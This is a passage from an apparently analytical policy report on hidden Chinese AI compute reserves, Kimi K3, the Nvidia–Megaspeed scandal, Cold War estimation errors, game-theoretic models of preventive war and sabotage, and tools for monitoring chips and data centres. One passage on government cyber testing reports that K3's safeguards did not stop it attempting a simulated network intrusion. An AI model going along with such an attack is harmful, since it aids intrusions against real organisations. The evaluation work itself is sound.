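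Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu, Reuters). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were both options (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The list cuts foreign companies off from American technology unless the seller has a licence. BIS confirmed that it was investigating, though an official told The Information that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

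Kratsios published no evidence, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* points out, but later reporting supports his claim about the chips. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB300. In November, Will DePue's analysis of K3's published weights also pointed to a GB200 or GB300. Neither source shows that Moonshot broke the law because, as OODA Loop notes, the rules at the time may have allowed a Chinese company to use such chips in Thailand.

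The distillation claim is weaker as an explanation of K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, and the US government had it withdrawn soon afterwards over security concerns, so Moonshot could have used its outputs only in the last weeks of K3's development. Moonshot may have copied older American models for longer. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge outright and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET.

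A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was well behind the best American models in hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choice on the target. K3 never did this, while the best American models did it for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

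These tests were small and covered one skill, so they can't settle how large the general gap is. They also gave some cause for concern, because K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Broader comparisons put the gap at several months. Lambert thought it had been six to nine months and had shrunk to perhaps three to five, which roughly agrees with scaling01's result on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that a preliminary score put K3 "exactly on the Chinese trend line", so anyone extending that line from earlier models would have expected something like K3 that summer. By autumn, after new American releases, Epoch AI's figure was back to six or seven months.

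The belief in a gap of "weeks" had some basis in the Artificial Analysis index. But the people who raised the alarm had compared a government figure of eight months, averaged over many skills, with a new model's best results. Part of the gap's apparent collapse came from that change of measure.

### The Nvidia scandal, November 2026

The third episode involved no new model. In late October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed had been passing information to Beijing. She was also close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Events then moved quickly:

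- On 8 November Huang admitted to an affair in a message to his staff.
- On 9 November Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 9 percent and closed more than 4 percent lower (*Nvidia shares fall 4pc as board investigates CEO Jensen Huang* (2026)).
- On 12 November Huang resigned, and the shares fell by 10 percent before the market opened (AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*).
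- On 16 November BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies.

Nobody has proved the spying allegation. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the US attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and that CNN found officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Beijing denies the claim. Jensen Huang told Trump he had known nothing about the alleged spying, and Nvidia says it has no reason to believe its secrets or national security were compromised.

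The government already knew much of what alarmed people in November. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and *The New York Times* reported an American investigation in October 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly briefed Trump in May 2026 on the intelligence about Huang, at least the second such warning in seven months, although Reuters could not confirm this. Officials had known about the suspected diversion for more than a year but had not closed the rental gap.

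The rule had probably been planned for some time, since the National Law Review calls it "long-awaited" and a bill with a similar purpose had already passed the House. But the timing looks political. Bessent had publicly said the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. According to ETV Bharat, Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule (The Vanguard USA). The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule takes effect.

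Malaysia also reacted before the end of the month, when its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In the same weeks, Nvidia reportedly paused server shipments to South-East Asia and Gigabyte made its statement about the Shanghai rack.

Very little of this changed the estimated lead. Epoch AI had already counted 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed in its April list of known cases. Even if all those chips reached China and no earlier total included them, they would add 4 percent to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China. With the leader's effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would shorten the lead by about five days.

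SemiAnalysis's November estimate would matter more. It implies that smugglers brought in 2 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000. If that is right, China's total would rise to about 4.3 million, and a lead estimated from chip counts would shrink by about two months. But SemiAnalysis's smuggling figure is the highest anyone has published, and most of those chips are probably already in use.

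Nvidia's shares fell partly for reasons unrelated to China's capacity, namely the loss of the company's co-founder and the prospect of stricter export rules.

### Two Cold War errors

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' hidden capacity before. The CIA has since declassified many of its estimates, and its official histories compare them with what the Soviet Union actually had.

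| US estimate | What analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1949 | First Soviet atomic bomb most likely in mid-1953, in mid-1950 at the earliest | Tested on 29 August 1949 |
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961 or 1962 | About 4 in 1961, a few dozen in 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | About 4 |

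The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came almost four years before the date the CIA thought most likely, and most of a year before the earliest date it thought possible. An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust on 3 September. On 20 September, when the samples were already being analysed, the CIA circulated a memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. President Truman announced the test three days later.

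The Soviets built their bomb quickly partly because spies in the American project had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which the Soviet device closely followed. One of the spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in January 1950, which came as a second shock.

The United States kept its advantage after the test. It had about 170 atomic bombs in 1949, and the Soviet Union had only just exploded its first. Truman still approved a large expansion of bomb production that October. At the end of January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and by April his advisers had drafted NSC-68, a plan for a much larger military build-up.

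The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the public that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States. American analysts knew roughly how many missiles Soviet factories could build but not how many they were building, and they assumed production was fast. The US Air Force argued for higher estimates than the other services did. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

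Satellite photographs ended the argument. The first usable film came back in August 1960, and by September 1961 the CIA had seen enough of the Soviet Union to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet leaders had deployed very few of their first missile, which was clumsy and slow to fuel, and were waiting for a better one. The United States had dozens of missiles by then, so the gap was in America's favour.

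Correcting the estimate did not reverse the response to it. In 1961 the Kennedy administration sped up its missile programmes even as the estimated missile gap was disappearing, and it went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The hydrogen bomb programme of 1950 also continued after the shock that prompted it had passed.

Analysts missed the Soviet bomb in 1949 because they were too confident about the limits of Soviet ability. A decade later they overcounted Soviet missiles because they gave too much weight to what the country could build, and the memory of 1949 may have pushed them that way. Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik fits better than he may have intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement that led people to overestimate the Soviet capability behind it.

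In a 2022 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl urge policymakers to be wary of claims of a new arms race, including one in AI. Their examples are the missile gap and the wartime race to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which had largely given up on a bomb by 1942. In both cases, they argue, the United States was racing a rival that was barely competing.

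Their warning applies only partly to the episodes of 2025 and 2026. R1 and K3 were real models that anyone could download and test. But people also inferred things from them that nobody could inspect, such as large stocks of secret chips or a rapid collapse of the American lead, and those claims resemble the missile gap more closely. Belfield and Ruhl's examples leave out 1949, which is a reason not to assume that every such fear is exaggerated.

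### What makes a revision alarming

The size of the correction explains little of the alarm. Anyone who switched from CAISI's eight months to scaling01's figure for K3 would have changed their estimate by about three months. Switching between two kinds of benchmark can change an estimate as much, usually without anyone noticing. Three other features stand out.

K3 came as a surprise because people had settled on one estimate of the lag and treated it as a minimum. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Epoch AI's range since 2023 is 4 to 14 months, so a gap of four or five months was near the low end of past gaps. An official who had heard "between four and fourteen" would have been less shocked than one who had heard "eight".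 A range doesn't always prevent surprise, though. The CIA's analysts gave one in 1949, and the Soviet bomb still came before the earliest date in it.

A revised estimate is more likely to become an emergency when the public has a symbol to attach to it. DeepSeek's cost figure attracted little public attention until its chatbot topped the app store. The Megaspeed investigation ran for two years before a scandal about a famous executive made it front-page news. Epoch AI's April estimate of all smuggled chips meant more for China's compute than anything specific to Megaspeed, but it was a number in a technical report. Sputnik was a symbol of this kind in 1957 because people could hear its radio signal for themselves.

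**A surprise raises doubt about what else is hidden.** R1's low cost was worrying whether people believed it or not. If the figure was right, DeepSeek had methods that made export controls much less useful. If it was wrong, DeepSeek must have had chips that nobody had counted, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed within days that it had about 50,000 H100s. Kratsios's statement about K3 and Thailand raised the question of how many other Chinese models had been made with restricted chips. In 1950, Fuchs's confession similarly suggested that the Soviet Union might have stolen more than the design of the first bomb.

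Five episodes are too few to show which of these features matters most, and all were picked because they caused alarm. Revisions that caused none are harder to find. JPMorganChase notes a case in the opposite direction, in which some people in China described Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, as a "reverse DeepSeek" that showed them how far ahead the United States was.

None of the AI episodes led to force, as far as is publicly known, though a covert operation against a laboratory or a data centre might not become public. Washington threatened sanctions, opened investigations and wrote an export rule, and investors sold shares and in most cases bought them back. The two governments kept talking throughout. On 16 November, the day BIS issued its rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

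## How hidden capability affects the case for preventive action

Washington responded to the Chinese surprises of 2025 and 2026 with threats of sanctions, investigations and export rules. Theories of war suggest why a larger surprise might lead to an attack, and why hidden capacity might deter one.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things, so in principle two states could always find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that each state has private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

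Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 percent chance next year. War would destroy a fifth of the value.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- If it waits, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war next year and will demand at least that much. The declining state keeps 0.36.

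A permanent 60–40 split in favour of the declining state would be better for both than war, because the rising state can expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting now. But both sides know that the rising state would want to renegotiate next year, so the declining state attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when

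$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting at time *t*, *B* is the value of everything they have to divide from then on, and δ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future. The left side measures how much the rising state's position improves in one period. The right side is what peace saves. If the odds of winning shift once and both states are patient, the condition becomes

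$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example Δ is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and the condition holds. Any shift above 0.25 would be enough.

Fearon's own condition is

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c*<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's cost of war. For patient states the right side is close to zero, so a much smaller shift is enough. The difference arises because Fearon treats the cost of war as a single payment, while in Powell's model the damage is permanent. A strike on a few data centres would be closer to Fearon's case, since their owners could rebuild them.

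Fearon stresses that the declining state in these models fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't expect the rival to attack it later. A government could therefore feel pressure to act against a rival's AI programme even if it doesn't believe the rival is planning a war.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because Powell's condition compares what the rising state gains in a single period with what the two states save by avoiding war. Five yearly shifts of 0.1 would move the balance as far as one shift of 0.5, but none of the smaller shifts alone would justify a war. An overhang is dangerous in this theory because it can turn several years of gradual change into one step.

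### A threshold for suspicion

Both models assume that each side knows how far power will shift. To include a hidden reserve, let *q* be the probability, in the declining state's judgement, that the reserve exists. Let *C* be the total cost of conflict to both sides, as a share of what is at stake. If the rising state would win today with probability *p*, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, the declining state gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> from fighting now. By waiting it gets, on average, 1 − (*p* + *q*Δ − *c*<sub>A</sub>). Fighting is better when

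$$q \times \Delta > C$$

If Δ is 0.5 and *C* is 0.2, the threshold for *q* is 0.4. Suppose the declining state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a secret reserve. The expected shift is then 0.05, well below the cost of conflict. If a leaked document raises the probability to 50 percent, the expected shift becomes 0.25 and attacking looks worthwhile, although the rival has done nothing new.

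These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured Δ or *C* for AI. The threshold also depends on how the model represents losses from war. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the value, as in Powell's version, the threshold is 0.5, and the same leak would only just reach it.

If the reserve would shift power only slightly, even certainty that it exists will not justify an attack. With Δ at 0.1, the expected shift is at most 0.1, which is less than a cost of 0.2. The hidden Chinese chips that researchers have estimated so far would change the American lead by a few months at most. They could create pressure to attack only if leaders believed that a few months of lead would matter a great deal.

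*Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines investments that a rival cannot observe. In their model, power shifts because a state chooses to invest in weapons. If the investment is visible and the threat of attack is credible, the state doesn't invest, and there is no war. If the investment is hidden, the state may hope to finish it before anyone notices. The rival, whose relative power would fall, may then attack on suspicion, even if the state has invested in nothing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

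The analogy with AI is imperfect because secrecy about chips is weaker evidence of a hostile plan than secrecy about weapons. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to hide restricted chips from American officials, whether or not Beijing plans to put them to military use. An analyst who treats every concealed server as part of a secret state programme would overestimate *q*.

Hidden strength can also prevent a settlement directly. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately, partly because Japan had much better intelligence. Japan could not tell the Russians this without giving away its plans, and they would have had no reason to believe it. A state with a secret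 AI method would be in a similar position, because describing the method convincingly might hand it to the rival.

### How much leaders expect AI to change

Estimates of Δ depend on beliefs about AI systems that don't exist yet. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) summarised it as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

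Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a dilemma in this for people who advise governments. Thoroughly informing leaders about what AI may soon do could make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared and means hoping that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. The same problem appears in the model, because a leader who expects little from AI sets Δ near zero and has no reason to act on any leak about hidden chips.

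*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of how large the shift might be. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Nuclear-armed submarines, which are central to deterrence because they are so hard to find, might then no longer be safe from attack.

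Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts, and none was confident of predicting how AI will change security. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper also lists the amount of computing needed to reach key AI capabilities as an open question that affects "race dynamics and preemption". Reasoning models add to the uncertainty, because with far more computation they may be able to do tasks they can't do with a small amount. A rival that tests a public model using little computation may therefore underestimate what the model's owner can do with a large stock of chips.

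Researchers disagree about where such uncertainty leads. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large and how near the danger is.

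### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the threat of preventive action as a basis for stability. Its authors are Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If every state knows this, they argue, none will try for a monopoly. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

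In the terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, MAIM is the threat that keeps a state from investing. The threat works well only if rivals can see the investment. A state that thinks it can finish a secret project before anyone notices has less reason to fear sabotage, and its rivals have more reason to act on weak evidence.

RAND researchers have been the proposal's most persistent critics. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were the first of them to assess it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the objections and offers an alternative:

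- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Intelligence about the other side's progress will not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
- A state that reaches superintelligence before anyone strikes could then block the strike, so the threat may encourage it to hurry.
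- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur could stop a large training run by disabling the one site that hosts it. Ordinary weapons can also hit data centres. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The objection that intelligence is unreliable is much harder to answer, and hidden reserves make intelligence less reliable.

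Covert sabotage also needs far less certainty than war does. Let *s* be the probability that an attack removes the reserve, so that the condition for attacking becomes

$$s \times q \times \Delta > C$$

Suppose sabotage costs a tenth as much as the war in the earlier example, or 0.02, and works a quarter of the time. With Δ at 0.5, sabotage looks worthwhile once *q* passes 0.16. If sabotage also has a one in ten chance of starting a war that costs 0.2, its expected cost doubles to 0.04 and the threshold rises to 0.32. Both thresholds are below the 0.4 for open war, so a leak about hidden capacity would probably lead to sabotage before war. The calculation assumes that successful sabotage prevents the shift altogether. Sabotage that only delays the rival by a few months gains less.

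### Why an attack might achieve little

Hidden reserves also reduce *s*, because an attacker cannot destroy capacity it cannot find. For Δ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, the table shows how sure an attacker must be that the reserve exists before attacking makes sense.

| Chance that the attack removes the reserve | Belief needed (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 40% | 1.0 |
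| Below 40% | Attacking is never worthwhile |

The same discovery can therefore raise one term and lower another. If a leak raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 but also reveals that the chips are spread over so many sites that an attack would work only half the time, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This is less than the cost of 0.2, so the leak doesn't justify an attack.

ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese compute suggest that a strike might achieve little. An attack that destroyed all the legally imported and Chinese-made chips, and nothing else, would leave China with about 1.5 million smuggled and rented H100e, slightly more than half its total. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the attack would add just under three months to the American lead.

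The attacker could not be sure of gaining those three months. The same attack would gain about 4.4 months if the numbers of smuggled and rented chips were at the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges, but only 1.6 months if they were at the high ends. Long afterwards, the attacker might still not know whether the rival had 800,000 chips left or 3 million.

The estimate could be off in either direction. Smuggled chips often sit in the same buildings as legal ones, so a real attack would destroy some smuggled chips too. If no other site were large enough, losing the largest one could also delay China's next big pre-training run by up to a year, even though the national chip count had hardly changed. But Chinese companies could use the surviving chips straight away for experiments, reinforcement learning and running existing models.

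Methods are even harder to destroy than chips. Once researchers understand a better training technique, bombing their data centre only stops them from using it there. A laboratory can also keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, and nobody could delete every copy of the weights that Chinese companies have already published. An attack could still stop a model's training, or eliminate a model if an intruder managed to erase all its copies.

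A failed attack would leave the attacker worse off, because the rival would know it was a target and would have strong reason to hide more, spend more and retaliate. Fearon argues that a technology which raises the odds of both total victory and total defeat can make war less likely if states care above all about survival. A rival's unknown reserves may deter a cautious leader in the same way.

Two RAND proposals would deliberately strengthen this effect. Mazarr suggests that the United States disperse, conceal, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and promise not to attack China's. The model is the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which Mazarr attributes to each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem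 more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They don't try to predict how AGI will develop, and want to avoid disaster "regardless of the course it takes".

One problem with Mazarr's proposal is that the concealment that makes an attack pointless may also make a rival suspect a larger reserve. Nuclear submarines suggest a partial solution. Governments have generally known roughly how many submarines a rival has, but not where they are. A rival that knew how many chips the other side had, but not where they all were, would see that an attack was likely to fail and would also know that the reserve was limited. Today's situation is closer to the reverse, since analysts can find many of the largest Chinese data centres but disagree widely about the total number of chips.

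### When doubt favours waiting

An uncertain state can also wait and learn more. In the earlier example *q* is 0.5, Δ is 0.5 and the cost is 0.2, so attacking now has an expected gain of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Suppose waiting would reveal whether the reserve exists, and an attack would still be possible afterwards with probability *w*. The state would then attack only if the reserve was real, so its expected gain from waiting would be 0.5 × *w* × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15*w*. Waiting is better if *w* is more than one third.

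Waiting becomes less attractive as the state grows more certain that its rival has hidden capability. If it already put the probability at 90 percent, it should wait only if the chance of still being able to attack later were above 93 percent. The example assumes that waiting would show whether the capability exists, but real intelligence may stay ambiguous for years.

Most hardware reserves leave time to wait before taking preventive action, because building one large site for scattered chips would be slow and visible. A secret method or an unreleased model leaves much less time, because its owner can use it on the chips it already has, and stolen weights might leave almost none.

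Learning more about a rival doesn't always lead to peace. Powell notes that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and this made Britain more willing to fight. A government that waits for better intelligence may end up attacking with more confidence.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one side gains everything. If so, it is reasonable to wait for a long time, because each step is small compared with the harm of a war. Mazarr concedes that beliefs matter as much as facts, and that leaders who expect a sudden leap might still try to stop it. According to Mazarr, neither government seems to think this way so far. American officials assume that they are ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters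 as much as having the best model.

### Which hidden reserves are most dangerous

This analysis rests on theory and historical analogy rather than direct evidence, because no state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop its AI progress. The analogies are also ambiguous. Although German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, Fearon concludes that this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself. The judgements below draw on the models and on what is known about each kind of reserve.

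| Hidden reserve | What an attacker could remove | Time before the owner can use it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret site with most of the rival's best chips | Most of it, once found | Weeks to months | Pressure to attack |
| Chips scattered among many firms | A small part | Weeks for experiments, a year or more for a very large site | Attack looks futile, and waiting is safe |
| Chips rented abroad | Nearly all of it, without force | Already in use | Pressure for stricter rules |
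| A secret training method | Almost nothing | One training run | Strong fear, but little to attack |
| An unreleased model that speeds up AI research | The chips that run it, and perhaps the weights | None | Pressure for sabotage |

Pressure to attack is greatest when a reserve is large, concentrated in a place the attacker knows, and about to be used. China's known reserves, which are mostly rented abroad or divided among many owners, lack those features.

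Unreleased models may worry Beijing more than Washington, since the leading American laboratories probably have the stronger ones. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, an American race to build it would carry a serious risk of war unless rivals didn't understand what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or rivals thought they could win. They consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required.

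Their third exception means that hidden capacity can also make its owner less likely to take preventive action. A Chinese government that knew it had large uncounted reserves might be content to keep racing, even if those reserves alarmed Washington. If it believed American laboratories were secretly far ahead, it might consider sabotage.

Katzke and Futerman worry most about a limited attack, using cyber operations or conventional weapons, that a rival thinks could erase the American lead without starting a nuclear war. Erasing the lead by destroying chips alone would be very hard. If American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, an attacker would have to destroy about 94 percent of American compute to bring the two sides level. If China had first narrowed the ratio to 4 to 1 by finding or pooling more chips, the attacker would have to destroy 75 percent, which is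 still too much for a limited attack. Interfering with one crucial training run would be much easier, but the laboratory could start again.

Open war between nuclear powers almost never makes sense in these models. In Powell's simplified condition, Δ cannot be greater than 1, so the condition can hold only if war destroys less than half of what is at stake. If leaders expect war to destroy more, no hidden reserve could justify it, however large or certain. The possible exception is an AI that makes an opponent's nuclear weapons useless, but an attack to prevent such an AI would have to come before it exists, while the country building it can still retaliate.

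## What monitoring can and cannot reveal

A government that suspects a rival of hiding AI capacity can look for it before deciding how to respond. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but small ones are much easier to hide, and a training method leaves almost nothing to find.

### Data centres and chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer detect it. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat, so it needs an array of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This looks odd from above because few American commercial buildings that small have even one cooling tower. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's. At 100 H100e, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

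The 10-megawatt threshold is supported by Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which identified every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the threshold is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Electricity records can also expose a data centre, because its load stays almost flat day and night. Cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, though, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. An outside government would need the local power company's help to get the records, and a determined state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

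Sales records cover more chips but are less useful for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, partly because it did not look for smaller sites.

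| Tool | What it can show | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | Trade that two countries record differently | Shipments with false labels | In use by researchers |
| Satellite images and power data | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | In use |
| Location checks on chips | A chip far from its declared address | Chips kept offline, and rented chips that are where they should be | Nvidia will require them of some foreign cloud companies, and a bill is pending |
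| Customer checks by cloud companies | Chinese companies behind large rentals | Small rentals and disguised owners | Part of the November rule on remote access |
| Network scans | Chips whose monitoring software is exposed | Protected networks, and where the chips are | One published find of 32 chips |
| Analysis of model weights | The type of chip behind a published model | Private models, and who owned the chips | Public code, little outside checking |

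Location checks are the newest of these tools. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. A signal's delay limits how far away the chip can be. Data takes almost 40 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and back through optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai.

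The American chip industry's trade association called such mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it but put nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

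The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which targets allied sales of chipmaking equipment to China. On 3 December all three were still pending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that one AI safety campaigner saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of such measures would pass.

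Even a perfect tracking system for Nvidia's chips would not cover Huawei's. It would probably find few of the chips smugglers have already delivered, since their owners have no reason to switch it on.

Network scans can reveal chips whose owners are careless about security. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava spotted them through Nvidia's own monitoring software, which outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password. The firm could not tell where the chips physically were. The find shows that restricted chips are in use on a Chinese state company's network, but it amounts to only about 80 H100e and tells us almost nothing about how many there are.

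Nvidia replied that recent court cases involve less than half of one percent of controlled products. That share counts only the smuggling that reached court. If a quarter of all smuggling does, which matches Epoch AI's guess at the detection rate, the true share could be as high as 2 percent, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 3 percent of the world's stock.

### Unreleased models and secret methods

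Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory can test a model before its release, and OpenAI has begun to let some in. They could measure the gap between a company's internal and public models better than any outsider can now. But a foreign government would learn only what the evaluators published, and would have to trust people its rival had let in. The reports California requires are confidential and concern risk, so they would not help that government either.

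The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes technical methods that would let a developer prove claims about its models, such as test results or the amount of computation used, without revealing secrets. If those methods worked, a rival could check the claims without trusting an evaluator, but the rival still couldn't tell whether the developer had another model it hadn't mentioned.

Methods are the hardest to monitor. Laboratories used to describe them in detail. OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both examples and urges companies to publish such details again.

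*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research in covert projects, in declared high-risk organisations and on declared chips, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Tracking hardware is a poor way to detect such research, because Barnett found that researchers can often develop a new method on eight H100s or fewer, and the strictest proposed treaty would require registration only above 16. An outside government therefore has to rely on spies, defectors and whistleblowers.

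### What a party could hide under an agreement

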